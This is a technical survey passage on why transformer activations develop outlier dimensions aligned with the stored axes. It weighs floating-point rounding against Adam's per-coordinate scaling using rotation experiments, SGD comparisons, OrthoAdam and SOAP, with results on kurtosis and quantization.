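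Bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many developers use for training, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.25 apart, so 50 + 0.1 rounds to 50 and the 0.1 is lost. Near 0.1, neighbouring numbers are only 1/2,048 apart, so a coordinate that holds only the 0.1 stores it with little error.

If the large feature instead points in a random direction, it adds about 1.4 to each of the 1,280 coordinates. Representable numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so a small value that shares a coordinate with the 1.4 is rounded 16 times as coarsely as it would be alone. If the large feature stays in one coordinate, the other 1,279 keep their precision. The same argument applies to 32-bit numbers, but their spacing is 65,536 times finer, so the benefit is correspondingly smaller.

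Floating-point rounding depends on the axes in which a vector is stored. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists floating-point numbers and Adam as reasons why these axes are always slightly privileged, and treats privilege as a matter of degree. The open question was whether rounding could make some coordinates many times larger than the rest.

### Rotating a trained model

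With single-scale RMSNorm, the rotation argument from the start of this reference applies exactly. Elhage and colleagues drew a random rotation and multiplied it into every matrix of the trained model that reads from or writes to the residual stream. This spreads every large coordinate over all 1,280 axes, but would not change the model's output if arithmetic were exact. If the alignment of large values with the axes had been protecting small values from rounding, the loss should have gone up noticeably.

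Rotation tended to raise the loss, but only by tiny amounts. The baseline's test loss was about 3.02 nats (a perplexity of about 20), and the loss differed much more between two training runs with different random seeds than between a rotated model and the original.

So a finished model gets almost no benefit from having its outliers on the axes, but rounding during training could still have put them there. The entries of a gradient can span many orders of magnitude, and rounding might distort them in a way that favors the axes in which they are stored. Testing this required training a network with the rotations built in.

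### Training with rotations built in

Elhage and colleagues generated random rotation matrices at initialization, kept them fixed, and applied them to the activations at every read from and write to the residual stream. A learned matrix directly next to each rotation could undo it, so the network can still represent every function it could before. The rotations change which axes the different parts of the network share.

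One model applied the same rotation R to every read from the residual stream and its transpose to every write. Its layers therefore all computed in the same axes, which differed from the stream's. The other model used a separate random rotation for each read and each write, so no two layers shared axes with each other or with the stream.

Both models trained about as well as the baseline. The loss curves differed slightly early on and converged to within noise after about a billion tokens. The kurtosis depended on where the researchers measured it:

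| Model | In the residual stream | In the axes where layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | far above 3 | the same axes as the stream |
| One shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as high as the baseline |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

For the right-hand column, they took the activations after the rotation, just before the matrix that feeds them into a feed-forward layer.

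### What the shared rotation tests

The shared-rotation result looks surprising, since the outliers seem to have moved out of the stream and into the layers. A little algebra shows why they had to be there unless rounding matters. In the notation used earlier, a layer of this model acts as

x → x + Rᵀ B f(A R x)

Write y = Rx for the vector in the axes where the layers compute. Multiplying both sides by R gives

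y → y + B f(A y)

This is an ordinary transformer layer. If the normalization is rotation-invariant and the embedding and output matrices also go through R, the loss depends on the stored weights in the same way as in the baseline. The gradients are then the same, so Adam takes the same steps. In exact arithmetic, the shared-rotation run is equivalent to a baseline run, and y has the baseline's heavy tails.

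Only the rounding in the running sum differs, because the computer now adds up the layers' outputs in the x coordinates. According to Nanda and Silverstein's hypothesis, large features cause small ones to lose digits to rounding in this sum. In the x coordinates, every large feature is spread across all the axes, so small features are not protected from this rounding. The outliers formed in the y coordinates anyway. Elhage and colleagues call this strong evidence against the floating-point hypothesis, and the algebra supports their conclusion, at least for rounding in the stream.

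The experiment is less decisive about rounding inside the layers, because the stored weights, their gradients and the layers' inputs are all still in the y axes, where the computer rounds them just as it does in the baseline. A version of the hypothesis in which rounded gradients cause the outliers would also predict heavy tails in y.

The shared rotation can't distinguish Adam from other causes that act on the stored weights either. It shows that the alignment follows the axes of the weights rather than those of the stream, as one would expect if Adam were responsible. Elhage and colleagues similarly attribute the alignment more to the computation inside the layers than to how the stream represents information.

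### Independent rotations and cooperation between layers

The model with independent rotations is more informative about the cause, because no change of coordinates turns it back into the baseline. A layer here acts as

x → x + Sᵀ B f(A R x)

with a new R and S every time. The matrix that effectively writes to the stream is W = SᵀB. The stored matrix B is therefore a rotated copy of W.

As shown earlier, SGD takes the same step whichever axes it works in, so with exact arithmetic the independent rotations would make no difference to training. Adam rescales each entry of B separately, which amounts to rescaling W along axes defined by S, and these axes differ for every matrix. So the model is equivalent to an ordinary transformer in which each matrix connected to the stream has its own randomly rotated Adam. He and colleagues make the same connection when they compare this experiment with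 their own tests of rotated optimizers, described in a later section.

The tails almost vanished in this model, so something that depends on the axes must have been shaping the weights in the baseline, and its effect must be much larger when all the layers share their axes. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the layers are "colluding", meaning that one layer can produce a small effect on its own, but most of the effect appears when all the layers act on the same coordinates.

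If layers share axes, their contributions could build up on a single coordinate. Suppose each of 20 layers adds 2 to the residual stream along its own seventh axis. With shared axes, the contributions add up to 40 on coordinate 7. If each layer has its own random rotation, the contributions are nearly perpendicular, so their sum has a length of only about 9 and changes a typical coordinate by about 0.25.

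That explains why contributions add up if each layer already favors the same axis, but neither it nor the experiment shows how the layers all come to favor coordinate 7 in particular. A natural next step would be to let groups of two, four or eight layers share a rotation and see whether the tails grow steadily with group size or appear suddenly. The study compares only the two extremes.

### How strong the case against floating point is

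The remaining argument against numerical precision as the cause comes from the loss of the independent-rotation model. Forcing the layers to work in unrelated axes didn't hurt performance, as it should have if networks needed aligned axes to cope with rounding. Elhage and colleagues consider this moderate evidence by itself, and the overall case against numerical precision strong but "not completely airtight".

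One loophole is that an effect can favor the stored axes without being useful. For example, rounding errors in the gradients might push weights towards the axes as a side effect. Independent rotations would then prevent the layers from reinforcing each other's errors, so the tails would vanish while the loss stayed the same. The results therefore fit rounding as well as they fit Adam. Rounding is less plausible because its effect is much smaller. It normally changes a gradient by a fraction of a percent, except in entries so small that the format turns them into zero, whereas Adam changes the direction of every step by a large angle, as in the earlier example with a 45-degree difference.

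That exception may matter in practice. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) used AdamW to train 6-billion-parameter models in two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16. Float16 has 5 exponent bits and bfloat16 has 8, so float16 covers a much smaller range and turns small values into zero sooner. In an example attention layer, quantizing the inputs to 8 bits produced 6.9 times as much error in the float16 model as in the bfloat16 model. The float16 model's learned scales in the preceding LayerNorm were also twice as spread out.

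The number format thus affects how badly a model quantizes, but in the opposite direction from what the original hypothesis implies. Float16 keeps 11 significant binary digits and bfloat16 keeps 8, so if outliers formed to protect digits, the bfloat16 model should have quantized worse. Ahmadian and colleagues point to float16's narrow range and the resulting numerical instability. They measured quantization error, not whether outliers align with the axes, and they found the usual outlier threshold of 6 too high to be useful for their models.

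### Limits of the design

The case against Adam rests on eliminating other causes, so it is weaker if the list of candidates is incomplete. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that Adam was the strongest axis-dependent operation they still knew of, and that a mechanism nobody had identified might be at work. In their abstract, they "confidently" rule out LayerNorm and floating-point precision as the source of the alignment, but only "provisionally conclude" that Adam is the cause.

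The experiments also tested only one model size, 200 million parameters. Dettmers and colleagues had reported that outliers become systematic only in much larger models, so a mechanism that matters little at this size could matter more at 6.7 billion parameters. Training settings also matter, even when the optimizer stays the same. In the 6-billion-parameter models of Ahmadian and colleagues, raising the weight decay from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced the accuracy lost to 8-bit quantization from 1.36% to 0.09%.

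Using kurtosis as the measure also limits what the experiments can show, because it detects large values only if they lie along the axes. The model with independent rotations may still have had enormous values along a few directions that didn't match any layer's axes.

The rotation experiments show that a transformer can train equally well without large values on its axes, but not that it can do without a large component in some direction. The rotated trained model certainly kept its large components, since a rotation preserves lengths. Testing whether those components are useful requires a different kind of experiment. Some later work overlooks this. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make trained networks easier to quantize, cites the rotation experiments as confirmation that outliers are not functionally necessary, because they disappear without a loss in performance.

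The most serious gap is that Anthropic trained every model in the study with Adam. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) point out that Anthropic identified Adam by ruling out other causes, without proving its role, and that Anthropic had suggested a more direct test, training with SGD, but left it to others.

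## Training the same model with SGD and with Adam

Anthropic left it to others to train one transformer twice, once with Adam and once with SGD, and compare the kurtosis of the two residual streams. If rounding or some overlooked part of the architecture causes outlier dimensions by itself, they should form in both runs.

SGD trains language models badly, which makes it hard to compare its effect on outliers with Adam's. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that SGD performs poorly at large batch sizes and approaches Adam's performance only as the batches shrink. An SGD model might therefore lack outliers just because it hasn't learned enough to develop them, so a fair comparison has to use models with the same loss.

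### A 12-million-parameter model

Caples and Neuhaus limited the compute needed for the comparison by using a transformer with only 12 million parameters. They trained it on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories simple enough that a model this size can learn to write coherent ones. With Adam, training took less than 15 minutes on one H100 GPU, and excess kurtosis rose during training and ended above 100.

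When trained using SGD with momentum, the same model needed about 16 times as many steps as with Adam to reach the same loss, and its excess kurtosis stayed near 0 throughout. Neither a lack of training time nor a worse model can explain the difference in kurtosis between the two runs.

The result also partly rules out an explanation that the rotation experiments left open, that rounding errors in the gradients might push weights towards the stored axes. The SGD run rounded its gradients too, for 16 times as many steps, without any visible drift. Rounding alone didn't produce outliers here, but it could still matter in combination with Adam, which magnifies very small gradients.

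Caples and Neuhaus's demonstration, which they call conclusive, is nearly so for this model, but it covers only one small architecture and one dataset of very simple prose.

### Four optimizers on a GPT-2 model

Kaul and colleagues ran a larger comparison on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, trained on C4, a collection of web text. The models used single-scale RMSNorm and softmax-1, a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. The Adam and RMSProp runs lasted 40,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens. The two SGD runs were eight times as long, to give them a chance to converge.

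| Optimizer | Steps | Perplexity | Mean kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| RMSProp | 40,000 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 320,000 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| Adam | 320,000 | 22.7 | 144 | 968 |

The last row comes from the paper's main experiments, which trained the same architecture with Adam on the longer schedule. The kurtosis and largest activation in that row exclude the first token, where they were 175 and 1,134.

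SGD with momentum is the most useful comparison. Its perplexity of 25.3 lies between those of the two Adam runs, both of which have a kurtosis of about 140. An Adam model with the same perplexity would almost certainly have outliers too, so the difference between the optimizers remains after matching on loss. It also remains after matching on the number of steps. Kaul and colleagues write that the SGD model has the highest perplexity and the Adam model the lowest, but in their results SGD with momentum has a lower perplexity than one of the Adam runs because of its longer schedule.

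SGD without momentum is a weaker test because its perplexity of 33.4 is far worse than Adam's. Part of the gap probably comes from smaller steps. Both SGD runs had a peak learning rate of 0.2, but momentum adds up past gradients, which makes steps up to ten times as large at the common setting β = 0.9.

RMSProp divides by √v, as Adam does, but has no momentum. The model trained with it had a kurtosis of 70.5, which suggests that this division is enough to produce outliers. The runs without momentum by He and colleagues, described earlier, also suggest this. Momentum may roughly double the effect, though the RMSProp model was also slightly worse than the Adam model.

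Kaul and colleagues round the SGD results to about 3, but one run had a kurtosis of 5.0. By the symmetry argument, an SGD model with this architecture should have a kurtosis of 3, and chance can shift that only slightly. For a random direction with 768 coordinates, the usual width of a GPT-2 model this size, the standard deviation of the kurtosis is about √(24/768), or 0.18. So something other than the optimizer probably favored the axes a little in that run. Dropout on the residual stream would do so if the run used it, because it sets random coordinates to zero. Numerical rounding is another possible cause. The effect is small compared with Adam's in either case.

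### How small steps make large weights

Kaul and colleagues also noticed that the largest weights in their Adam-trained models are those that act on the outlier coordinates. They inferred that Adam must give these weights larger updates than the others. But as shown earlier, Adam's step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Weights can differ greatly, however, in how consistently their steps point in the same direction.

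In the 40,000-step schedule, the learning rate rises to 0.001 over 2,000 steps and then decays along a cosine curve, so the learning rates sum to about 20. A weight that Adam pushed in the same direction at every step could move by about 20. If the steps had random signs, the weight would typically move about 0.12, the square root of the sum of the squared learning rates.

Under Adam, even a weak preference for one coordinate can therefore produce very large weights if it persists. This calculation doesn't explain where the preference comes from.

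### An image classifier on which SGD keeps up

He and colleagues avoided the difference in training speed by choosing a task that suits SGD. They trained a network of fully connected layers to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network had six residual layers of width 1,024, about 15 million parameters, and no attention. With learning rates of 3 for SGD and 0.003 for Adam, training accuracy rose at similar speeds.

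Neuron-RMS kurtosis peaked at around 40 in individual layers with Adam. It was always lower with SGD, with or without normalization layers, and fell during training in the normalized network. Both optimizers ran for the same number of steps and reached similar accuracy, so this is the best-controlled comparison, though the network is the least like a language model.

The outliers also depended on the data. He and colleagues found it important to whiten the images first, which means transforming the inputs to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. They separately trained an 86-million-parameter vision transformer on ImageNet with AdamW. Its kurtosis, averaged over layers, peaked at about 20 and then dropped sharply, while language models of similar size reach much higher values. So Adam alone does not determine how large outliers become, even in a standard transformer.

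### Are the large components gone or only turned?

As with the independently rotated model, a low kurtosis in an SGD model could mean either that the model lacks large components or that it has them in directions away from the axes. The largest activation in the GPT-2 models drops from 432 to 17.8, but a rotation or a smaller overall scale of the stream could also cause that drop. Telling the two cases apart requires a quantity that rotation cannot change.

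In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) measured the length of the first token's vector in three-layer transformers trained on an artificial task. Each sequence begins with a start token. Most later tokens are drawn with fixed probabilities that depend only on the token before. After any of three trigger tokens, the next token is instead a copy of the token just before the trigger.

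With Adam, the start token's vector grew linearly in length during training until it was far longer than the other tokens' vectors. With SGD, this growth did not occur, although the start token still attracted much of the attention. Here SGD prevented a large component from forming, rather than rotating it away from the coordinate axes.

The experiment shows that Adam can affect the size of activations as well as their direction, but it isn't direct evidence about outlier dimensions because it concerns massive activations on one token. The change in size is again probably due to Adam taking near-full steps after the gradients have become small, since broken rotation symmetry doesn't explain it by itself. In a one-layer version of the task, the loss was close to its minimum within 1,000 steps, but the attention scores for the start token kept growing.

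Guo and colleagues found the same linear growth in checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model. In the three-layer models, replacing softmax with ReLU in the attention layers also removed the long vector, even when the models were trained with Adam. So massive activations in this task need both Adam and softmax.

### Changing the learning rate and epsilon

Changing Adam's settings is a less drastic test than replacing Adam. In He and colleagues' 130-million-parameter models, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced kurtosis without slowing convergence. At 1.2 billion parameters, lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0006 did the same.

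They also varied ε. For two weights whose values of √v are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the table shows how many times larger the first weight's multiplier, η/(√v + ε), is than the second's:

| ε | Ratio of the two multipliers |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 99 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 |

At the largest value of ε, Adam updates the two weights almost as SGD would. In the 130-million-parameter models, raising ε from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ steadily lowered kurtosis, while changes below 10⁻⁶ made little difference. This is the expected pattern if scaling each weight separately causes the outliers.

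However, a larger ε also shortens the steps. For the weight with √v = 10⁻⁶, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ cuts the step by about 90%. Since a lower learning rate also reduces outliers, the ε experiments can't separate the effect of weaker per-weight scaling from that of smaller steps. A control run would need to keep the original ε and lower the learning rate until the average step size matched that of the run with the larger ε.

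How much a larger ε slows training also depends on the model. At 130 million parameters, He and colleagues saw no noticeable slowdown for values below 3 × 10⁻⁴. At 7 billion parameters, an ε of 10⁻⁵ reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but significantly slowed training. The low-kurtosis model at this size therefore learned less from the same data, so the kurtosis comparison is not between models with equal loss.

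A third set of runs gives a better match. In these, He et al. trained versions of OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on books and Wikipedia. They raised the learning rate, then ε, and finally quantized the weights and activations to 8 bits. The table covers a standard transformer with LayerNorm, one with gated attention, and their own design without standard normalization layers.

| Design | Learning rate and ε | Kurtosis | Perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
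|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0004, 10⁻⁸ | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 |
| Standard | 0.001, 10⁻⁸ | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | 0.001, 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Gated attention | 0.0004, 10⁻⁸ | 28.8 | 15.08 | 18.7 |
| Gated attention | 0.001, 10⁻⁸ | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | 0.001, 10⁻⁵ | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.54 |
| Without standard normalization | 0.0004, 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 | 15.15 | 15.78 |
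| Without standard normalization | 0.001, 10⁻⁸ | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Without standard normalization | 0.001, 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 |

Raising ε lowered kurtosis in all three designs and slightly improved full-precision perplexity, so worse training can't explain the lower kurtosis. Raising the learning rate had a less consistent effect, leaving kurtosis at 28.8 in the gated model.

Raising ε in the standard transformer cut its kurtosis by almost a third, yet its 8-bit perplexity rose from 59.0 to 216.2, so lower kurtosis does not always make a model easier to quantize. One possible reason is that the reported kurtosis is an average over layers, while a single badly quantized layer can ruin the output. The 8-bit perplexities are also noisy, with standard deviations of 10.7 and 87.5 across samples of calibration data, and quantization ruined both models. Across the three designs,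 however, lower kurtosis does go with much lower quantization error.

Massive activations respond less regularly to the learning rate. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with AdamW and recorded the largest activation:

| Learning rate | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000075 | 11.8 | 1,447 |
| 0.00015 | 10.7 | 2,251 |
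| 0.0003 | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| 0.0006 | 10.0 | 3,773 |
| 0.0012 | 10.2 | 2,723 |

The two lowest learning rates gave smaller activations but also worse models. Among the three learning rates with similar perplexity, the highest gave the smallest activation. Other settings affected the largest activation as much or more. Turning off weight decay raised it from 3,818 to 12,275, and training on twice as many tokens lowered it to 1,848. The rule that smaller steps mean smaller outliers therefore doesn't extend to massive activations at this scale.

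### What the SGD results imply about useful outliers

A reader of the TinyStories study asked what would happen if a model trained with Adam were then trained with SGD. The authors guessed that the privileged basis would persist, because they thought nothing in SGD works against features that lie along the axes. SGD doesn't favor the axes either, and there are so many other directions that a model is extremely unlikely to start out aligned with the axes by chance.

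This fits the equivariance of SGD, which means that it doesn't favor the axes but doesn't necessarily undo an existing alignment either. The absence of outliers under SGD isn't evidence that they are harmful, because a large component works equally well in any direction, and SGD would end up without aligned outliers even if large components were useful.

*S2D* nevertheless cites the lower kurtosis under SGD as evidence that extreme magnitudes are mostly artifacts of optimization rather than necessary for the model to function. The GPT-2 comparison supports part of this claim, because it shows that a model can reach a perplexity of 25.3 with almost no outliers on its axes. But a model trained with Adam may have come to rely on the outliers it developed. The BERT-base experiment described earlier, in which deleting two coordinates nearly doubled the loss, suggests that some models do.

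Opinions also differ on whether the outlier coordinates carry information. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input, because the same coordinates are large regardless of the text. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking activations into interpretable parts, align with the outlier coordinates. Both could be right if a coordinate has a large constant value and smaller variations that depend on the text.

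The SGD language models in these comparisons have at most 130 million parameters, but better training methods could allow larger tests. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) trained a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters using a modified SGD called SGD-LL, which reached a loss of 3.28, compared with 3.21 for Adam and 4.78 for ordinary SGD. SGD-LL includes gradient clipping, which limits unusually large gradients. For a test of outliers, the clipping would have to scale the whole gradient by a single factor, because clipping each entry separately would itself make the updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored.

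## Running Adam in a rotated basis

Replacing Adam with SGD both removes the individual step sizes for each weight and stops training from depending on the axes in which the weights are stored. A cleaner test keeps Adam's update rule and changes only the axes in which Adam applies it. If outliers come from Adam's use of the stored axes, they should shrink in this test, even though the optimizer still has momentum and divides by √v.

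The test requires no change to the network. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, and let Qw be the weights w in rotated coordinates. By the chain rule, the gradient in these coordinates is Qg, where g is the ordinary gradient. If Adam turns the rotated gradients into a step s̄, subtracting s̄ from Qw is equivalent to subtracting Qᵀs̄ from w. We can therefore keep the weights in their original coordinates, rotate each gradient before Adam receives it, and rotate Adam's step back. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) gives the same derivation for a method of splitting training across devices.

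### OrthoAdam

Kaul and colleagues turned this idea into an optimizer called OrthoAdam. It draws a random orthogonal matrix Q for each of the network's parameter tensors at the start and keeps it fixed throughout training. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g as usual.
2. Rotate it: ḡ = Qg.
3. Apply Adam's usual rule to ḡ, keeping both running averages in the rotated axes, to get a step s̄.
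4. Rotate the step back, s = Qᵀs̄, and subtract ηs from the weights.

If Q is the identity, this is ordinary Adam. Using independent rotations in Anthropic's model was similar to using this optimizer, but those rotations were part of the network. OrthoAdam uses rotations only during training, so the finished model is a standard transformer.

The most direct comparison uses the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 setup from the SGD experiments, with single-scale RMSNorm and softmax-1. In models trained for 40,000 steps, replacing Adam with OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis from 140 to 3.0 and the largest activation from 432 to 43.5, while perplexity rose from 26.6 to 26.8. With eight times as many steps, kurtosis on tokens after the first was 144 with Adam and 7.3 with OrthoAdam, and perplexity was 22.7 and 22.8, respectively. Kurtosis rose slightly in the last layers of the two smallest OrthoAdam models,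 and Kaul and colleagues left the cause to future work.

Their main experiments compare a model that has ordinary softmax and Adam with one that has softmax-1 and OrthoAdam. Each cell shows the first model's value followed by the second's:

| GPT-2 size | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens | Perplexity with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 31.9 → 31.8 | 314 → 7.6 | 78 → 7.0 | 68.5 → 33.9 |
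| 130 million | 22.9 → 22.8 | 515 → 10.1 | 142 → 7.3 | 680 → 24.0 |
| 350 million | 16.4 → 16.3 | 820 → 3.1 | 162 → 3.1 | 118,507 → 17.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 13.4 → 13.3 | 1,657 → 3.1 | 352 → 3.0 | 3,578 → 13.6 |

At the two larger sizes, they trained no models with only one of the changes. At 130 million parameters, softmax-1 alone barely changed kurtosis on later tokens (142 without it and 144 with it), so the reduction on those tokens requires OrthoAdam. But OrthoAdam is not enough by itself, because large outliers return if the model has ordinary softmax or per-channel scales, as the next section describes.

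The last column of the table reflects outliers in the weights, since the activations stayed in full precision. Kaul and colleagues also ran a harsher test of the activations, storing both weights and activations in 8 bits with one scale per tensor. Perplexity rose from 13.4 to 45.1 for the 1.4-billion-parameter baseline and from 13.33 to 13.45 for the modified model.

Kurtosis predicts this damage imperfectly. A Llama-style baseline with 130 million parameters had a kurtosis of 170 on later tokens, slightly more than the GPT-2 baseline of the same size. With 4-bit weights, the Llama-style model's perplexity rose only from 17.4 to 21.5, while the GPT-2 model's rose from 22.9 to 680.

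As with SGD, a kurtosis near 3 doesn't show whether the activation vectors became shorter. In the modified 350-million-parameter model, the largest activation on later tokens, averaged over layers, was 333. The largest of 1,024 Gaussian-looking coordinates is usually three to five times the typical size, so a vector containing a 333 should have a length of roughly 2,100 to 3,600. The baseline's largest activation was 3,801, and a vector is at least as long as its largest coordinate, so at this model size much of the length may have spread across the axes instead of disappearing. At 1.4 billion parameters, the same estimate gives a length of 1,200 to 2,000 for the modified model, compared with at least 7,051 for the baseline, so the vectors did become much shorter.

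### Storing and applying the rotations

As written, OrthoAdam treats each tensor as one long vector. A 768 × 768 weight matrix has 589,824 entries, so a full rotation matrix for it would have about 348 billion entries. Any practical version therefore has to build its rotations from smaller pieces. Kaul and colleagues publish no memory or timing figures.

Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, describe a way to rotate the weights of a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters. They shuffle the weights, arrange them in a three-dimensional block, apply a rotation matrix along each of its three sides, and then repeat the process. If each side had length 500, a round would need three matrices of 250,000 entries each, while a single matrix that rotated all the weights together would need about 16 quadrillion entries.

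Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, use a simpler method. They shuffle the weights, divide them into groups of 768, and apply the same 768 × 768 rotation to every group. This requires storing only the shuffled order and the rotation's 589,824 entries. Rotating the gradient and rotating the step back each take 768 multiplications per weight, or 1,536 in total. By the usual estimate, the forward and backward passes together take three multiplications per weight for each token, or about 1.5 million per weight for their batches of 491,520 tokens. The rotations therefore add about 0.1% to the arithmetic.

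Small groups seem to be an adequate substitute for a full rotation. When Zhang and colleagues varied the group size, the effect on training stopped changing well below 768.

### A random rotation also evens out the step sizes

OrthoAdam is a less clean test than it looks, because a random rotation removes much of Adam's adaptivity. Suppose a tensor has 768 weights whose gradients have random signs, with a typical size of 1 for half the weights and 0.01 for the other half. Ordinary Adam gives the second half a multiplier 100 times as large. After a random rotation, every coordinate mixes all 768 weights and has an average squared gradient of about 0.5. The multipliers then differ by only a few percent, and OrthoAdam behaves much like Adam with one v shared by the whole tensor.

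Zhang and colleagues observed this effect in GPT-2. When they trained the model with Adam in randomly rotated axes, the values of v were more concentrated at the end of training than with ordinary Adam.

OrthoAdam's low kurtosis could therefore come from the new axes or from the more equal step sizes. Separating the two explanations requires a rotation that leaves the step sizes as unequal as before.

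### Shampoo and SOAP

Shampoo, whose update rule is in the earlier table of optimizers, computes its axes from the gradients. It approximates a version of Adagrad that keeps a matrix of products between all pairs of gradient entries and multiplies each gradient by that matrix's inverse square root. For an m × n weight matrix, this matrix would have (mn)² entries. Shampoo replaces it with two smaller matrices, P, which accumulates GGᵀ, and N, which accumulates GᵀG.

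Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *SOAP*, proved that an idealized Shampoo is the same as AdaFactor running in a rotated basis. AdaFactor is a memory-saving version of Adam that estimates v from the row and column totals of the squared gradients. Let the columns of A be the eigenvectors of P, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let the columns of B be the eigenvectors of N, with eigenvalues μⱼ. The rotated gradient is G′ = AᵀGB. The expected sum of squares in its row i is

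aᵢᵀ E[GGᵀ] aᵢ = λᵢ

where aᵢ is the i-th column of A. The expected total for column j is μⱼ by the same argument. AdaFactor therefore divides entry (i, j) of G′ by the square root of λᵢμⱼ/Σλ. Shampoo does exactly the same in this basis if it multiplies G by P^(−1/2) on the left and N^(−1/2) on the right, with an overall scale correction. The proof uses this exponent instead of the original −1/4, and averages over the whole dataset instead of sums over past steps.

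SOAP replaces AdaFactor with Adam and keeps the rotation. For each weight matrix, a step goes as follows:

1. Rotate the gradient: G′ = AᵀGB.
2. Update v with the squared entries of G′.
3. Rotate the momentum in the same way and divide it by √v.
4. Rotate the result back, by multiplying with A on the left and Bᵀ on the right, and subtract η times this from the weights.
5. Update the running averages P and N. Every ten steps or so, refresh A and B by multiplying each by its matrix, P or N, and making the columns orthogonal again.

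The learned rotation takes a lot of memory. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, Adam stores two running averages, which total about 4.7 million numbers. SOAP also stores P, N, A and B, which brings the total to about 24.8 million. Rotating the vocabulary side of the embedding and output layers would require matrices of 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so SOAP does not rotate that side. But SOAP learns faster. In language models with 360 and 660 million parameters and large batches, Vyas and colleagues found that it needed over 40% fewer steps and over 35% less time than AdamW. A later section covers memory and speed at larger scale.

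SOAP has two useful properties for outliers. The first is that its updates to weight matrices don't depend on the stored axes, even though it runs Adam. As with Shampoo, rotating G to RG turns P into RPRᵀ, so its eigenvectors become RA. Adam then receives (RA)ᵀRGB = AᵀGB, the same input as before, and rotating its output back gives the original step multiplied by R. Eigenvectors are unique only up to order and sign, but neither affects the final step. SOAP leaves the vocabulary side of matrices unrotated, which doesn't matter here because a rotation of the residual stream acts on their other side. Updates to per-channel scales and biases do depend on the stored axes, since SOAP trains these parameters with ordinary AdamW.

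The second property is that SOAP doesn't even out the step sizes as a random rotation does. For example, suppose a weight matrix has two rows and

P = (1, 0.9; 0.9, 1)

where the semicolon separates the rows. In the stored axes, both rows have an average squared gradient of 1, so Adam scales them about equally. In the eigenbasis, the averages are 1.9 and 0.1, and the scales differ by a factor of more than 4. This holds in general, because the diagonal of a symmetric matrix is most uneven in its eigenbasis. If strongly unequal step sizes caused outliers whatever the axes, SOAP should produce plenty of them.

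### Outliers with SOAP

He et al. trained 130-million-parameter transformers with four optimizers: AdamW, SOAP (AdamW in Shampoo's eigenbasis), AdaFactor, and AdaFactor in the same eigenbasis. In both pairs, the rotated version produced much lower kurtosis. The result held for other batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. Both rotated optimizers also converged faster per step, so less learning doesn't explain the lower kurtosis. The transformers used scale-free RMSNorm, so they had no per-channel scales for AdamW to train separately.

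The effect is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of Adam, since AdaFactor computes v differently and still benefits from the rotation.

He and colleagues also added SOAP to the OPT-125m experiments described in the previous section. All the runs in this table have a peak learning rate of 0.001, an ε of 10⁻⁸ and no dropout, and each cell gives the value for AdamW followed by the value for SOAP:

| Design | Neuron-RMS kurtosis | Perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
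|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 → 5.1 | 15.40 → 14.80 | 59.0 → 16.4 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 → 16.7 | 14.99 → 14.65 | 17.0 → 15.6 |
| Without standard normalization | 12.0 → 1.2 | 14.96 → 14.71 | 15.6 → 14.9 |

The AdamW run with an ε of 10⁻⁵ had an 8-bit perplexity of 216, which makes SOAP's quantization result look even better, but the two runs differ in ε as well as in their axes. SOAP was the only optimizer setting that left the standard design usable at 8 bits. Of the three designs, only the standard one combines LayerNorm with ordinary attention, the conditions under which OrthoAdam does badly.

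SOAP lowered the gated model's kurtosis only to 16.7, which is close to the 16.0 reached by raising ε and three times the kurtosis of the standard design with SOAP. Yet quantization raised the gated model's perplexity by 1.0 point, compared with 1.6 for the standard design. Gated attention reduces outliers under AdamW, so one would expect combining it with SOAP to leave the fewest. He and colleagues don't explain why it doesn't.

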